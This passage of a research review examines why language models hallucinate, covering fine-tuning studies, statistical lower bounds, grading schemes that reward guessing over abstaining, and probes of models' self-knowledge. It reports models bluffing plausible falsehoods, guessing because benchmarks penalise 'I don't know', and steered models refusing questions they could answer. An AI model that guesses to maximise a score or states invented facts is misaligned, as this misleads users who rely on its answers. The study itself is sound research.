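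This supports the commenter's case better than Gekhman's experiment did, because a model can learn new facts in fine-tuning without much harm to what it already knew. It doesn't show what the model does when asked a question whose answer it never learned.

### What a model says when it has no answer

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested that directly in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They proposed that when a model has no useful association, it falls back on a "hedged prediction", the response that would minimise the combined loss over the unfamiliar training examples. If so, its responses to unfamiliar questions should depend on the responses that trainers paired with such questions in fine-tuning.

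Kang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning two copies of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice exam questions with four options. For the first copy, the correct letters were evenly distributed. For the second, they replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with one of two letters, each used half the time. Both copies favoured the right answer on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first copy moved towards giving each letter a quarter of the probability, and the second moved towards an even split between its two letters. The copies differed only in those training labels, so the labels must have caused the difference.

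This is good evidence for Gao's mechanism, and the four-candidate example illustrates it in prose. When a model falls back on a default biography, the text has the right structure but plausible, wrong details. Kang and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary biographies gave roughly as much detail for obscure people as for well-known ones, but got more of it wrong.

*PRISM* (2026) describes a less extreme case, studied by Ghosal and colleagues, in which a model is fine-tuned on facts it has stored only weakly. This training can lead the model to ignore cues about the particular subject and bluff with generic, plausible answers, even when it has the relevant knowledge.

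### More accurate demonstrations, less accurate models

In *FLAME*, Lin, Luyu Gao and colleagues (2024) found that training on more accurate demonstrations made a model less accurate, the opposite of what we would expect if hallucination came from errors in the demonstrations. They had Llama 2 7B write biographies with and without documents from a search system. Wikipedia supported 55.4% of the facts in the biographies written with documents and 39.1% in those written without. They then fine-tuned the model on each set and tested it without documents on 183 other people. It scored 37.9% after training on its own unaided biographies and 35.7% after training on the more accurate ones.

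That is a small difference for 183 biographies, but a second kind of training made it much larger. Direct preference optimisation takes pairs of texts and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. When Lin and colleagues preferred the document-based biographies to the unaided ones, the score fell to 23.5%. When they paired two of the model's unaided biographies and preferred the more accurate one, it rose to 41.6%. The model seems to have learned from the document-based biographies to include kinds of detail it could not supply by itself.

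They saw a similar effect with general instructions and a 70-billion-parameter model. After training on human-written answers, it made an average of 21.1 correct and 26.8 false statements per biography. Replacing the human answers to factual questions with the model's own changed this to 19.9 correct and 19.5 false. The human answers had therefore added 7.3 false statements per biography and only 1.2 correct ones.

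A model's own answers are an imperfect substitute for human-written ones, because they can contain hallucinations that training then reinforces. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on Qwen 3 4B, using 3,468 human-written conversations. They found no benefit from Lin and colleagues' approach, and got better results by editing the human answers to fit the model's knowledge.

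One method, taken from earlier work, cut the claims to which the base model gave low probability. The paper's own method, Recall Rewrite, tested each claim with five questions and collected two answers to each from the base model. It kept a claim if at least two questions drew a supporting answer and no more than two drew a contradicting one. About 79% of the claims that required knowledge passed, so the base model could not reliably recall roughly a fifth of them. Another model removed the claims that failed and could write a refusal if too little remained.

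These are the results for biographies of 500 people. The counts of unsupported claims are approximate and follow from the other two measures.

| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 36.0% |
| Model's own, for factual questions | 6 | 5,066 | 9,800 | 34.0% |
| Human, low-probability claims cut | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 | 45.1% |
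| Human, edited by Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 56.2% |

Cutting low-probability claims from the training data removed about a third of the unsupported claims in the model's output, with hardly any loss of supported ones and no increase in refusals. One would expect this if training on claims beyond the model's knowledge had taught it to make claims it could not support. Recall Rewrite removed far more unsupported claims, but largely by making the model refuse half the requests, and it also halved the number of supported claims. Almost all the refusals concerned people about whom the ordinary model had hallucinated. On a second test, covering fields such as computing, finance and geography, the model also refused some requests about well-known subjects.

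### Can demonstrations teach "I don't know"?

Recall Rewrite used only supervised fine-tuning, so imitation training can teach a model to abstain. Gekhman and colleagues had shown this more simply by changing the reference answer for every unknown fact to "I don't know". With half the dataset relabelled, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. That is about 36% of all questions answered correctly and 22% wrongly, compared with 43% and 57% before. Its guess rate, the share of wrong answers among wrong answers and abstentions combined, fell from 100% to about 35%. Further training also no longer reduced its accuracy on the questions it answered.

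These results count against the strongest version of the imitation argument, which holds that only a different objective can help. The objective here was still maximum likelihood, but no ordinary demonstrator could have written the data, because the right answer to "Where is Benedict located?" depended on whether PaLM 2-S could already give the location. If a person had written "I don't know" whenever she didn't know the answer, the model would have learned to say it in response to the questions she couldn't answer.

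The trainer must therefore find out what the model has already learned, which takes a lot of computation. Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million model runs to classify their short questions, and the labels apply only to that model. Long answers are harder to classify because each may contain dozens of claims. Nevertheless, according to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta chose fine-tuning examples for Llama 3 that matched what the model had learned in pretraining. *PRISM* describes another approach, SEAL, which trains the model to reject training targets that do not fit what it has already learned, so nobody has to label them in advance.

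Schulman and Goldberg preferred reinforcement learning. The trainer then needs to know only whether an answer is right, but the scoring has to give the model a reason to abstain when it is unsure. Kang and colleagues demonstrated this by adding an abstain option to their exam questions. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a random guess among four options scored 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, but increasingly abstained when there was no penalty for it. Without that penalty, answering has a positive expected score only above 60% confidence, so the model with four candidate authors should abstain.

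Longer texts need something to judge their accuracy, and a reward model used for this can have the same problem as the model it trains. Kang and colleagues trained a reward model, built on Llama 2, on GPT-3.5 texts that contained many true facts Llama 2 had not learned. It learned to give high scores to claims it could not assess. They trained a second reward model on Llama 2's own texts, in which unfamiliar claims were mostly false, so it learned to give such claims low scores. In plot summaries, 45% of claims were true after supervised fine-tuning, 54% after reinforcement learning with the first reward model and 80% with the second. For biographies, the figures were 47%, 50% and 59%.

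## Would a model trained on flawless data still hallucinate?

Gao's argument explains why a model that imitates truthful people can state falsehoods, but not how often. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) derived a minimum rate of hallucination. They assumed error-free training text and considered facts that, unlike comparisons between numbers, follow no rule a model could learn, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday. A model cannot work out such a fact if it has never read it.

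Their result concerns factuality. They saw no clear statistical reason for a model to be unfaithful to a document in its input, because a developer can compare the output with the document and discard the mistakes.

### Facts that appear only once

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people mentioned only once. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the person it describes doesn't appear in the other 999. The next statement from the same source should therefore have about a 20% chance of being about someone new. This is called the Good–Turing estimate.

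A model that matches its source will write about people missing from its training text as often as the source does. It has no information about their birthdays, so it will get 364 out of 365 of them wrong, and about 20% of all its birthday statements will be false. The number of facts that appear only once in the training text indicates how much that text has left out, but the model may have memorised those facts, so they are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong.

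The 2023 proof also relies on assumptions about how evenly probability is spread over the unseen facts. According to *Innovation* (2026), one version of the bound weakens as the training text grows, until it guarantees nothing. Kalai and Vempala needed a further regularity assumption to remove this dependence on the amount of text.

### From judging text to writing it

Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues at OpenAI generalised the result in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. A revised version appeared in *Nature* as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They argued that a model that writes only valid text must, in effect, be able to tell valid text from invalid text. If that distinction is hard to learn, writing without errors must be hard too.

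They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, which each contain at least one falsehood. "I don't know" counts as valid. The generation error rate G is the total probability the model gives to texts in E.

Now imagine a test in which half the items come from the training distribution, so they are all valid, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can take this test if we count a text as "valid" when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. If C is the share of items it misclassifies, then

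G ≥ 2C − |V| / |E| − δ.

The ratio |V|/|E| is usually small, because there are many more wrong answers than right ones. A question about someone's birthday, for example, has one correct date and 364 incorrect ones.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration in an unusual sense. It is the difference between how often the model generates texts to which it gives a probability above 1/|E| and how often the training distribution produces those same texts. It does not directly measure whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

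Maximum-likelihood training tends to make δ small. If the model gives the group too much total probability, scaling down every probability in the group by the same factor and renormalising would reduce the log loss, so training should not settle there as long as the model is flexible enough to make that adjustment.

The proof treats the two kinds of classification mistake separately:

- **Errors that the model classifies as valid.** Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. But the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to G as to C.
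- **Valid texts that the model classifies as errors.** Let b be the share of the training distribution that falls at or below the threshold. These texts make up b/2 of the test. The model must generate texts below the threshold with a probability of at least b − δ, and valid ones can account for at most |V|/|E| of that, since there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least b − δ − |V|/|E|, must be errors.

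Adding the two cases gives the bound.

A model that has never seen one person's birthday might give every date a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. It is right about all the false dates and wrong about the true one, which makes C = ½. With δ = 0, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.73%.

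### How firm is the 20%?

For a large set of arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues proved that, with a probability of at least 99%,

G ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that give the only answer to their question, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays, m = 364. If s = 0.2 and δ = 0, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18% with a hundred million examples, but only about 8% with a million. It approaches the often-quoted 20% as the data grow. The guaranteed minimum cannot be much higher than that, because Kalai and colleagues also constructed a calibrated model with an error rate of about s. That model memorises every answer it has seen, copies the text's abstentions, and otherwise guesses.

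The theorem assumes that people ask about things in proportion to how often the training text covers them. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic but say that error rates may be even higher when it fails. Error rates could also be lower. If users mostly ask about celebrities, whose birthdays appear many times in the training text, the model will have been trained on most of the answers.

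Kalai and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Miao and Kearns that largely confirmed in real models the relationship between hallucination, facts seen once and calibration.

### Errors that the missing facts don't explain

Country capitals appear so often in training text that s is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong. s should also be low for book and article titles, since personal web pages, publication lists and other people's references repeat them. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations.

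Kalai and Vempala acknowledged this and suggested that limited model capacity might be one cause. That explanation treats hallucination as a defect. Letting the model consult a database of titles compiled from the same training text could help repair it, because the database would be more reliable than the model.

Letter counting is another example. In ten separate trials, DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. Models of this kind receive the word in chunks, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, which makes individual letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and found the single D.

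The general bound covers these errors too, because a model that misclassifies many valid and invalid texts will also generate errors. But we can't tell from the bound why the model misclassifies them. The cause could be a missing fact, which no architecture can supply, or a poor representation, which a better architecture can fix. Noisy data can also add errors.

### Why hallucination is still avoidable

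A model that always replies "I don't know" never states a falsehood. The bound allows for this through δ. Suppose that 5% of the replies to birthday questions in the training text are "I don't know" and the rest are dates. A model that always abstains gives that reply 95 percentage points more often than the training text does, so δ = 0.95. This cancels the classification term, and the bound falls below zero.

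The theorem shows that matching the distribution of text conflicts with avoiding errors. It does not show that hallucination is unavoidable, and Kalai and Vempala explicitly warned against reading their result that way. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a database and a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else, though it would imitate human text poorly.

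Adding human abstentions to the training text does not remove the conflict, because those abstentions reflect what the writers knew. Gekhman and colleagues' relabelled data worked better because it tied abstention to the model's own knowledge, which gave the model a different distribution to match.

The bound also applies to sampling from the model's full distribution, but greedy decoding can produce hallucinations too. Suppose a model gives 5% to "I don't know" and spreads the other 95% evenly over 365 dates. "I don't know" is by far its most probable complete answer, but greedy decoding chooses one token at a time. If dates begin with the month, "January" has a probability of about 8%, so the model starts with a month and then has to invent a day.

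### The argument from computability

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) reach a much stronger conclusion with a different argument in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They represent the truth as a function f that assigns exactly one correct output to every input, and count a model as hallucinating if its output differs from f's on even one input.

Their proof uses diagonalisation, the method by which Georg Cantor showed that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. They list the models, including every stage of training, as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. They then define f(s₀) as something other than h₀'s output on s₀, f(s₁) as something other than h₁'s output on s₁, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one input. A small change to the construction makes each model wrong about infinitely many.

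The argument is valid, but it has little bearing on chatbots. Its "truth" is defined as whatever the listed models fail to output, so it need not correspond to any question people ask. The same argument applies to a list of calculators. It also doesn't establish how often models err on ordinary questions. Infinitely many inputs can together be very rare in practice. For example, there are infinitely many questions longer than a billion words, but nobody asks them. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) states this position in its title.

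The definition also makes no exception for abstention. Since f allows only one correct output for each input, "I don't know" counts as a hallucination unless it happens to be that output. A model that always answered "I don't know" would therefore be counted as hallucinating on almost every input, even though it never stated a falsehood.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) repeat the argument in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* and conclude that a hallucination-free language model is mathematically impossible. They add an argument from the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given computer program will ever finish running. Turing proved that no program can do this correctly in every case. Any model that always answers yes or no must therefore be wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, someone could correct those answers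 and solve the problem.

But they give their model only those two outputs. A model that ran each program for an hour, answered "yes" if the program finished, and otherwise said "I don't know" would never be wrong. Computability limits how many questions a model can answer correctly, but the model can still say "I don't know" to the rest.

### Why a model might keep guessing

Even if training after the pretraining stage can teach a model to abstain, assistants still guess when they are unsure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* attributes this to the tests that developers use to compare models. Most award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model gets the highest average score by never abstaining.

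Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, uses another language model to grade replies to real users, and its instructions could lead to a lower score for "I don't know" than for a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, shows how much the choice of score matters. These are the results for two OpenAI models:

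| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Abstained | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Guess rate | 25% | 97% |

o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it also gave almost four times as many wrong answers. When prompted to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's accuracy had been lower because it abstained, not because it could answer fewer questions correctly.

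### What a wrong answer should cost

A test can discourage guessing by deducting points for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability c can expect

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is positive when c(1 − t) > (1 − c)t, which simplifies to c > t. The model should therefore answer only when its confidence exceeds t.

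For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2, which would set the threshold at two-thirds.) Answering then earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average at 80% confidence and loses 0.2 at 70%. Giving 0.75 points for abstaining and deducting nothing for errors creates the same incentive as the 3-point penalty. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading is the case t = 0, where answering raises the expected score whenever there is any chance of being right.

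The best value of t depends on the use. A made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", in which the scoring for wrong answers and abstentions is included in the question. When the scoring is hidden, a cautious model does better under one penalty and a bold model under another, but the same model can adapt to both penalties if they are stated.

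They tested whether this would make a simple way of reducing hallucination more attractive to developers. A model answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The table gives average scores with and without this check. For the last two columns, the prompt stated a rule equivalent to losing one point for each wrong answer.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | With check | Score, rule stated | With check |
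|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy but raised its score under the stated rule, so whether a developer kept the check would depend on which of the two measures they used to choose methods.

### A statistical fact or an incentive problem?

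Hallucination is plausibly both a decoding and data defect and an alignment failure, at different stages of training, but the evidence for the two differs in kind. The bound on hallucination is a theorem about models that match the distribution of their training text. If its assumptions hold, cleaning the data cannot remove the errors it predicts, which is a serious problem for any defect explanation that relies only on cleaner references. The bound also fits the alignment explanation, since the training objective rewards matching text even where that means inventing a date.

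The mathematics behind the claim about grading is very simple, but the empirical evidence that benchmark scores are the main reason assistants still guess is indirect. Kalai and colleagues point out that developers publicise these scores and use them to choose between models and training methods, but they did not train a model under the new grading to measure whether it hallucinated less. GPT-5-mini is a partial counterexample, because OpenAI released it even though abstaining lowered its accuracy.

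Stating the penalty did not stop the models from guessing too much, either. When the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, all four models in the experiment had negative average scores without the consistency check, so they would have done better by abstaining every time. Perhaps they could not tell which answers were likely to be wrong, or earlier training had left them too ready to answer. Better grading would give developers a reason to work on either problem, but it would not by itself solve the first.

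Search can supply many missing facts, but some birthdays are not published anywhere, and right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

### Criticism and adoption

The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* objected that the paper's central idea was not new. The objection is fair when applied to penalties for wrong answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues trace these penalties to work from 1970, and several national exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used them. They add the proposal to state the penalty in the question and to change the main benchmarks instead of creating more specialised ones. They had reason to doubt that specialised tests would be enough, because Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which they cite, found that hallucination benchmarks had struggled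 to gain traction.

InfoQ's *OpenAI Study Investigates the Causes of LLM Hallucinations and Potential Solutions* (2025) noted that people disagree about what hallucinations are. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (2026), Horokh and Rizzo's notes on a lecture by Kalai at MIT, defines a hallucination as false information that a language model outputs. The definition matters here because abstention avoids hallucination under this one, but usually not under Xu and colleagues'.

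Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the more practical difficulty that users rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers. A model could learn to abstain when a prompt mentions penalties for wrong answers and still guess otherwise. Their scheme also sorts every reply into correct, wrong or abstaining, which leaves out hedged answers and long texts with a few mistakes.

Kalai and colleagues cite the "net score" in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 as an example of a developer already penalising errors. A correct answer adds one point and a wrong answer subtracts one, so guessing raises the expected score only above 50% confidence. They suggest making this an open rubric by including the scoring rule in the prompt. In its published guidelines for its models, OpenAI also ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but does not say by how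 much.

Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, reports calibration error alongside accuracy. This does not replace a penalty for wrong answers, because a model could answer every question wrongly, report 0% confidence each time and still have a perfect calibration score.

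## Do models know when they do not know?

A penalty for wrong answers helps only if a model can detect which of its answers are likely to be wrong. The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested kept answering even when they would have scored better by always abstaining. Perhaps they lacked the ability to detect likely errors. If they had that ability and answered anyway, that would be an alignment failure in a stricter sense than a mismatched training objective, because they could have done better.

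### Telling misalignment from incompetence

OpenAI's *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced Codex, a GPT model fine-tuned on public code, and proposed a test for this distinction. Suppose a model outputs B when the user would prefer A. If it cannot output A, it is just incompetent. It is misaligned if it can output A and can tell whether the user wants A or B.

A model counts as capable of a task if a better prompt, a change to its internals, or fine-tuning on much less data than it saw in pretraining can get it to do the task. It also counts if it succeeds at another task that requires this one.

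The Codex team applied the test to buggy code. They put example code before each problem in the prompt, and some of the examples contained subtle mistakes common on GitHub, such as off-by-one errors. Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after good ones, so it was capable of better. Instructing it to write correct code helped only a little. The gap grew with model size, as one would expect from imitation, since buggy code tends to follow buggy code and larger models match such patterns better.

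The team did not test the second condition directly. They assumed that fine-tuning could easily teach Codex to detect an instruction to write correct code. They also conceded that unusual prompts might make a model unable to write good code, but thought this unlikely to matter much for Codex, because GitHub contains plenty of bad code.

To apply the test to hallucination, let A be "I don't know" and B an invented author. Any fluent model can write "I don't know", so it meets the first condition. But users want that reply only when the model's answer would be wrong, so to meet the second condition the model must have some signal that it would be.

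Gekhman and colleagues' experiment with relabelled data is some evidence of a signal. After fine-tuning, their model abstained on many new questions that it would otherwise have got wrong. By the Codex definition, this suggests a latent ability, although fine-tuning may have created the ability rather than brought it out.

### Asking a model about its own answers

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) looked for such a signal in Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Most of the tests used pretrained models that had not been turned into assistants, so any signal in those tests must have come from learning to predict text.

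In one test, a model answered a question and was then asked whether its answer was "(A) True" or "(B) False". P(True) is the probability it gave to "(A)". Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 worked examples, it was reasonably calibrated, and the 52-billion-parameter model's answers were far more likely to be right when P(True) was above 50%. Results also improved when the model saw five of its own attempts at a short question before judging one of them.

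Larger models were better at judging their own answers. The answers a model rated as probably true were more accurate than its answers overall, and this gap grew with model size. However, small models' answers were easier for models of every size to judge. As models improve, the mistakes they have to catch in their own answers also become more plausible.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, before proposing one. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the target for that question was two-thirds. They then fine-tuned the model to predict these targets from the question alone.

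The table gives the largest model's results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen question the model can usually answer gets a higher P(IK) than a randomly chosen one it usually can't. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Test questions | After training on trivia only | After training on trivia, arithmetic, stories and code |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
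| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The ability transferred only partly to new tasks, though it transferred better in larger models. A model trained to predict which trivia questions it could answer did little better than chance on stories. Calibration transferred worse than ranking. The trivia-trained models were mostly underconfident on the new tasks, and on stories they gave uniformly low probabilities. Training on four tasks improved predictions on word problems, which were in neither training set, but made the model overconfident about them.

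To test whether P(IK) reflects self-knowledge or only how hard a question is for anyone, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a document relevant to the question, as it should if it tracks whether the model can answer. So P(IK) probably reflects some self-knowledge, along with a good deal of general knowledge about which questions are hard.

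A model that had a signal of its own uncertainty did not necessarily use it. When the researchers replaced the last option in a multiple-choice question with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. Providing twenty examples did not fix this. Imitation training does not specifically teach a model to express its own uncertainty in calibrated assertions.

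### Ignorance and error despite knowledge

A model can also give a wrong answer when it knows the right one. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) separated these errors from ignorance by asking each question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling. If a model never gave the right answer, they classed its error as ignorance. If it was right all six times, they asked again with a different prompt and counted any wrong answer as an error despite knowledge. They excluded questions the model got right one to five times.

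One study tested three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on two sets of trivia questions. Even when the prompt asked for entirely factual and precise answers, the models gave wrong answers to 4% to 12% of the questions they had previously got right six times. Mistral's model, for example, had correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean but answered "Pacific Ocean" with this prompt. When the prompt included three false answers to other questions, the error rate rose to between 11% and 24%.

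Adding an instruction to be factual "regardless of any issues in the text" corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors despite knowledge, depending on the model and prompt, but at most 3.2% of the errors from ignorance. This difference is partly built into the definitions, since a model that fails six times will probably fail a seventh. *HACK* therefore also tested a method that did not rely on rewording the prompt, which was to alter the models' activations, the numbers that pass between layers as a model processes text. This removed up to 22% of the errors despite knowledge and less than 8% of the others.

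Frontier models also make this kind of error. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote 2,925 descriptions that each broadly fitted two similar scientists but included one fact that ruled out one of them. A simple version describes a physicist who made major contributions but did not formulate special relativity, and offers Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as answers. A model may pick Einstein because it strongly associates him with relativity. Across eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% when the models had to reply with only a name. In many cases, the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately.

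Hu and colleagues found similar errors in models' answers to 500 everyday problems. Many models, for instance, advise walking to a car wash 50 metres away, presumably because people usually walk short distances. Gemini was wrong on 3.6% of the problems, GPT on 8.8%, Claude on 16.2% and DeepSeek on 36.4%.

These errors look more like slips than alignment failures, as when someone calls a friend by another friend's name. They seem to meet the Codex conditions, since the models were capable of the right answer and nobody wants the car left at home. But nothing in these experiments shows that a model detected the conflict and answered anyway. The errors are also close to the case that the Codex team wanted to exclude, in which an unusual prompt stops a model from using an ability it normally has.

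### Looking inside the model

A more direct way to find a signal is to train a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's activations to predict something about its output, such as whether it is true. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) reviews the main results. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers to detect false statements from activations, and Burns and colleagues found directions corresponding to truth without using labels. Orgad and colleagues later reported that models sometimes encode the correct answer while generating a wrong one. In 2025, Gekhman and colleagues compared scoring candidate answers from a model's activations with scoring them from the probabilities it gave to the words. Scoring from activations worked better, with a relative gap of 40%.

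A probe can pick up information that plays no part in what the model does. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *Do I Know This Entity?* by changing the activations and observing the effect. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into a few active features from a large dictionary. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if a model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

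Some features were active almost exclusively on known entities and others almost exclusively on unknown ones, whatever the type of entity. The "unknown" feature responded to "Turquoise Submarine" and "20 Angry Men", for example, but not to the real titles. To test whether such a feature affects behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues added its direction d to the activations x:

x_new = x + αd,

where α sets the strength. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the 2-billion-parameter chat model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and it could also make the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Removing that direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. With a stronger "known" feature, the model invented facts about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it had previously declined to discuss.

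The "unknown" feature appears to work by weakening recall. When it was strong, parts of the network that normally collect facts from the position of the entity's name attended less to the name.

This is the best evidence here that a model can have a usable signal of its own ignorance before it answers. It also supports part of the alignment explanation, because the features were present in the base model, which had only learned to predict text. Later training seems to have connected this signal to refusals. The unmodified chat model still answered some questions about unknown entities, so the connection was incomplete.

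The evidence has limits. The added vectors were about twice as large as the activations, and the effects were weaker in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly on average. When asked whether it was sure it knew an unknown entity, the smaller Gemma model still leaned towards "yes".

Anthropic gave a related account of its own models in 2025, in which the model declines to answer by default and recognising a name switches off the refusal. If this is right, we would expect errors about names that a model recognises but knows little about, because the name would switch off the refusal even though the model lacks the fact the user wants.

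Recognising an entity is therefore not enough. Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that predict errors among the questions a model does answer. The best predictor in an earlier Gemma model was a feature that also activates on text about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a police statement that someone's condition "was not disclosed". It separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.732, which is well above chance, but relying on it alone would lead to many mistaken refusals.

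### How much of the knowledge is hidden?

Villuri and colleagues doubted that researchers need to look inside a model to find most of this knowledge. They asked small models whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. A Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters answered "YES" every time, so it scored 50%, but a linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

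Most of that information was also in the model's output probabilities. Let the margin be

m = log p(YES) − log p(NO).

The model answers "YES" whenever the margin m is above zero. If m is about 4 for valid conclusions and about 2 for invalid ones, the model will say "YES" to both, although a cutoff of 3 would separate them. The real margins overlapped, but a cutoff chosen on other problems still raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly by shifting the margins so that zero was a good cutoff.

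| Qwen model | Accuracy when limited to YES or NO | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| 4 billion | 92.3% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| 8 billion | 94.3% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

The probe's advantage over the margin shrank from 0.076 to 0.008 as the models grew. Some hidden information remained, since the probe was right 63% of the time on the 82 problems that the 4-billion-parameter model got wrong. The smallest model's bias towards "YES" did not come from training on human preferences, because the base model already had it.

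These were artificial logic problems, so the results may not carry over to facts about the world. Still, they suggest a simpler explanation than concealment. A model can have good information but a badly placed threshold for acting on it, and adjusting a single number can largely repair that defect.

When the models wrote their own conclusions, the case for hidden knowledge was weaker still. Villuri and colleagues predicted correctness from ten visible features of the text, such as length and completeness. For the 4-billion-parameter model, these features gave an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe of the activations. The models often failed by writing fragments, which a reader can spot without access to activations. This doesn't show that the activations contained nothing more, but a successful probe is poor evidence of hidden knowledge unless researchers compare it with predictions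 from the visible text.

Two other studies from 2026 made similar comparisons. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) combined all the output-side information available when a model answers, then added the model's activations. This raised AUROC by only about 0.004 for open-ended answers and 0.039 for multiple choice. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that activations early in a model's reasoning added little to a prediction that already accounted for question difficulty. However, they could still help separate right from wrong answers to the same question, which difficulty cannot explain.

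A probe may also compute the answer itself instead of finding it in the model's activations. *Grounding Probes* (2026) points out that a probe with several layers can do this, whereas a linear probe can only use what the activations already encode in a simple form. Its linear probes detect hallucinations from the activations of a separate "observer" model. That may be a useful way to catch errors, but it is not evidence that the model that wrote the text encoded them as errors.

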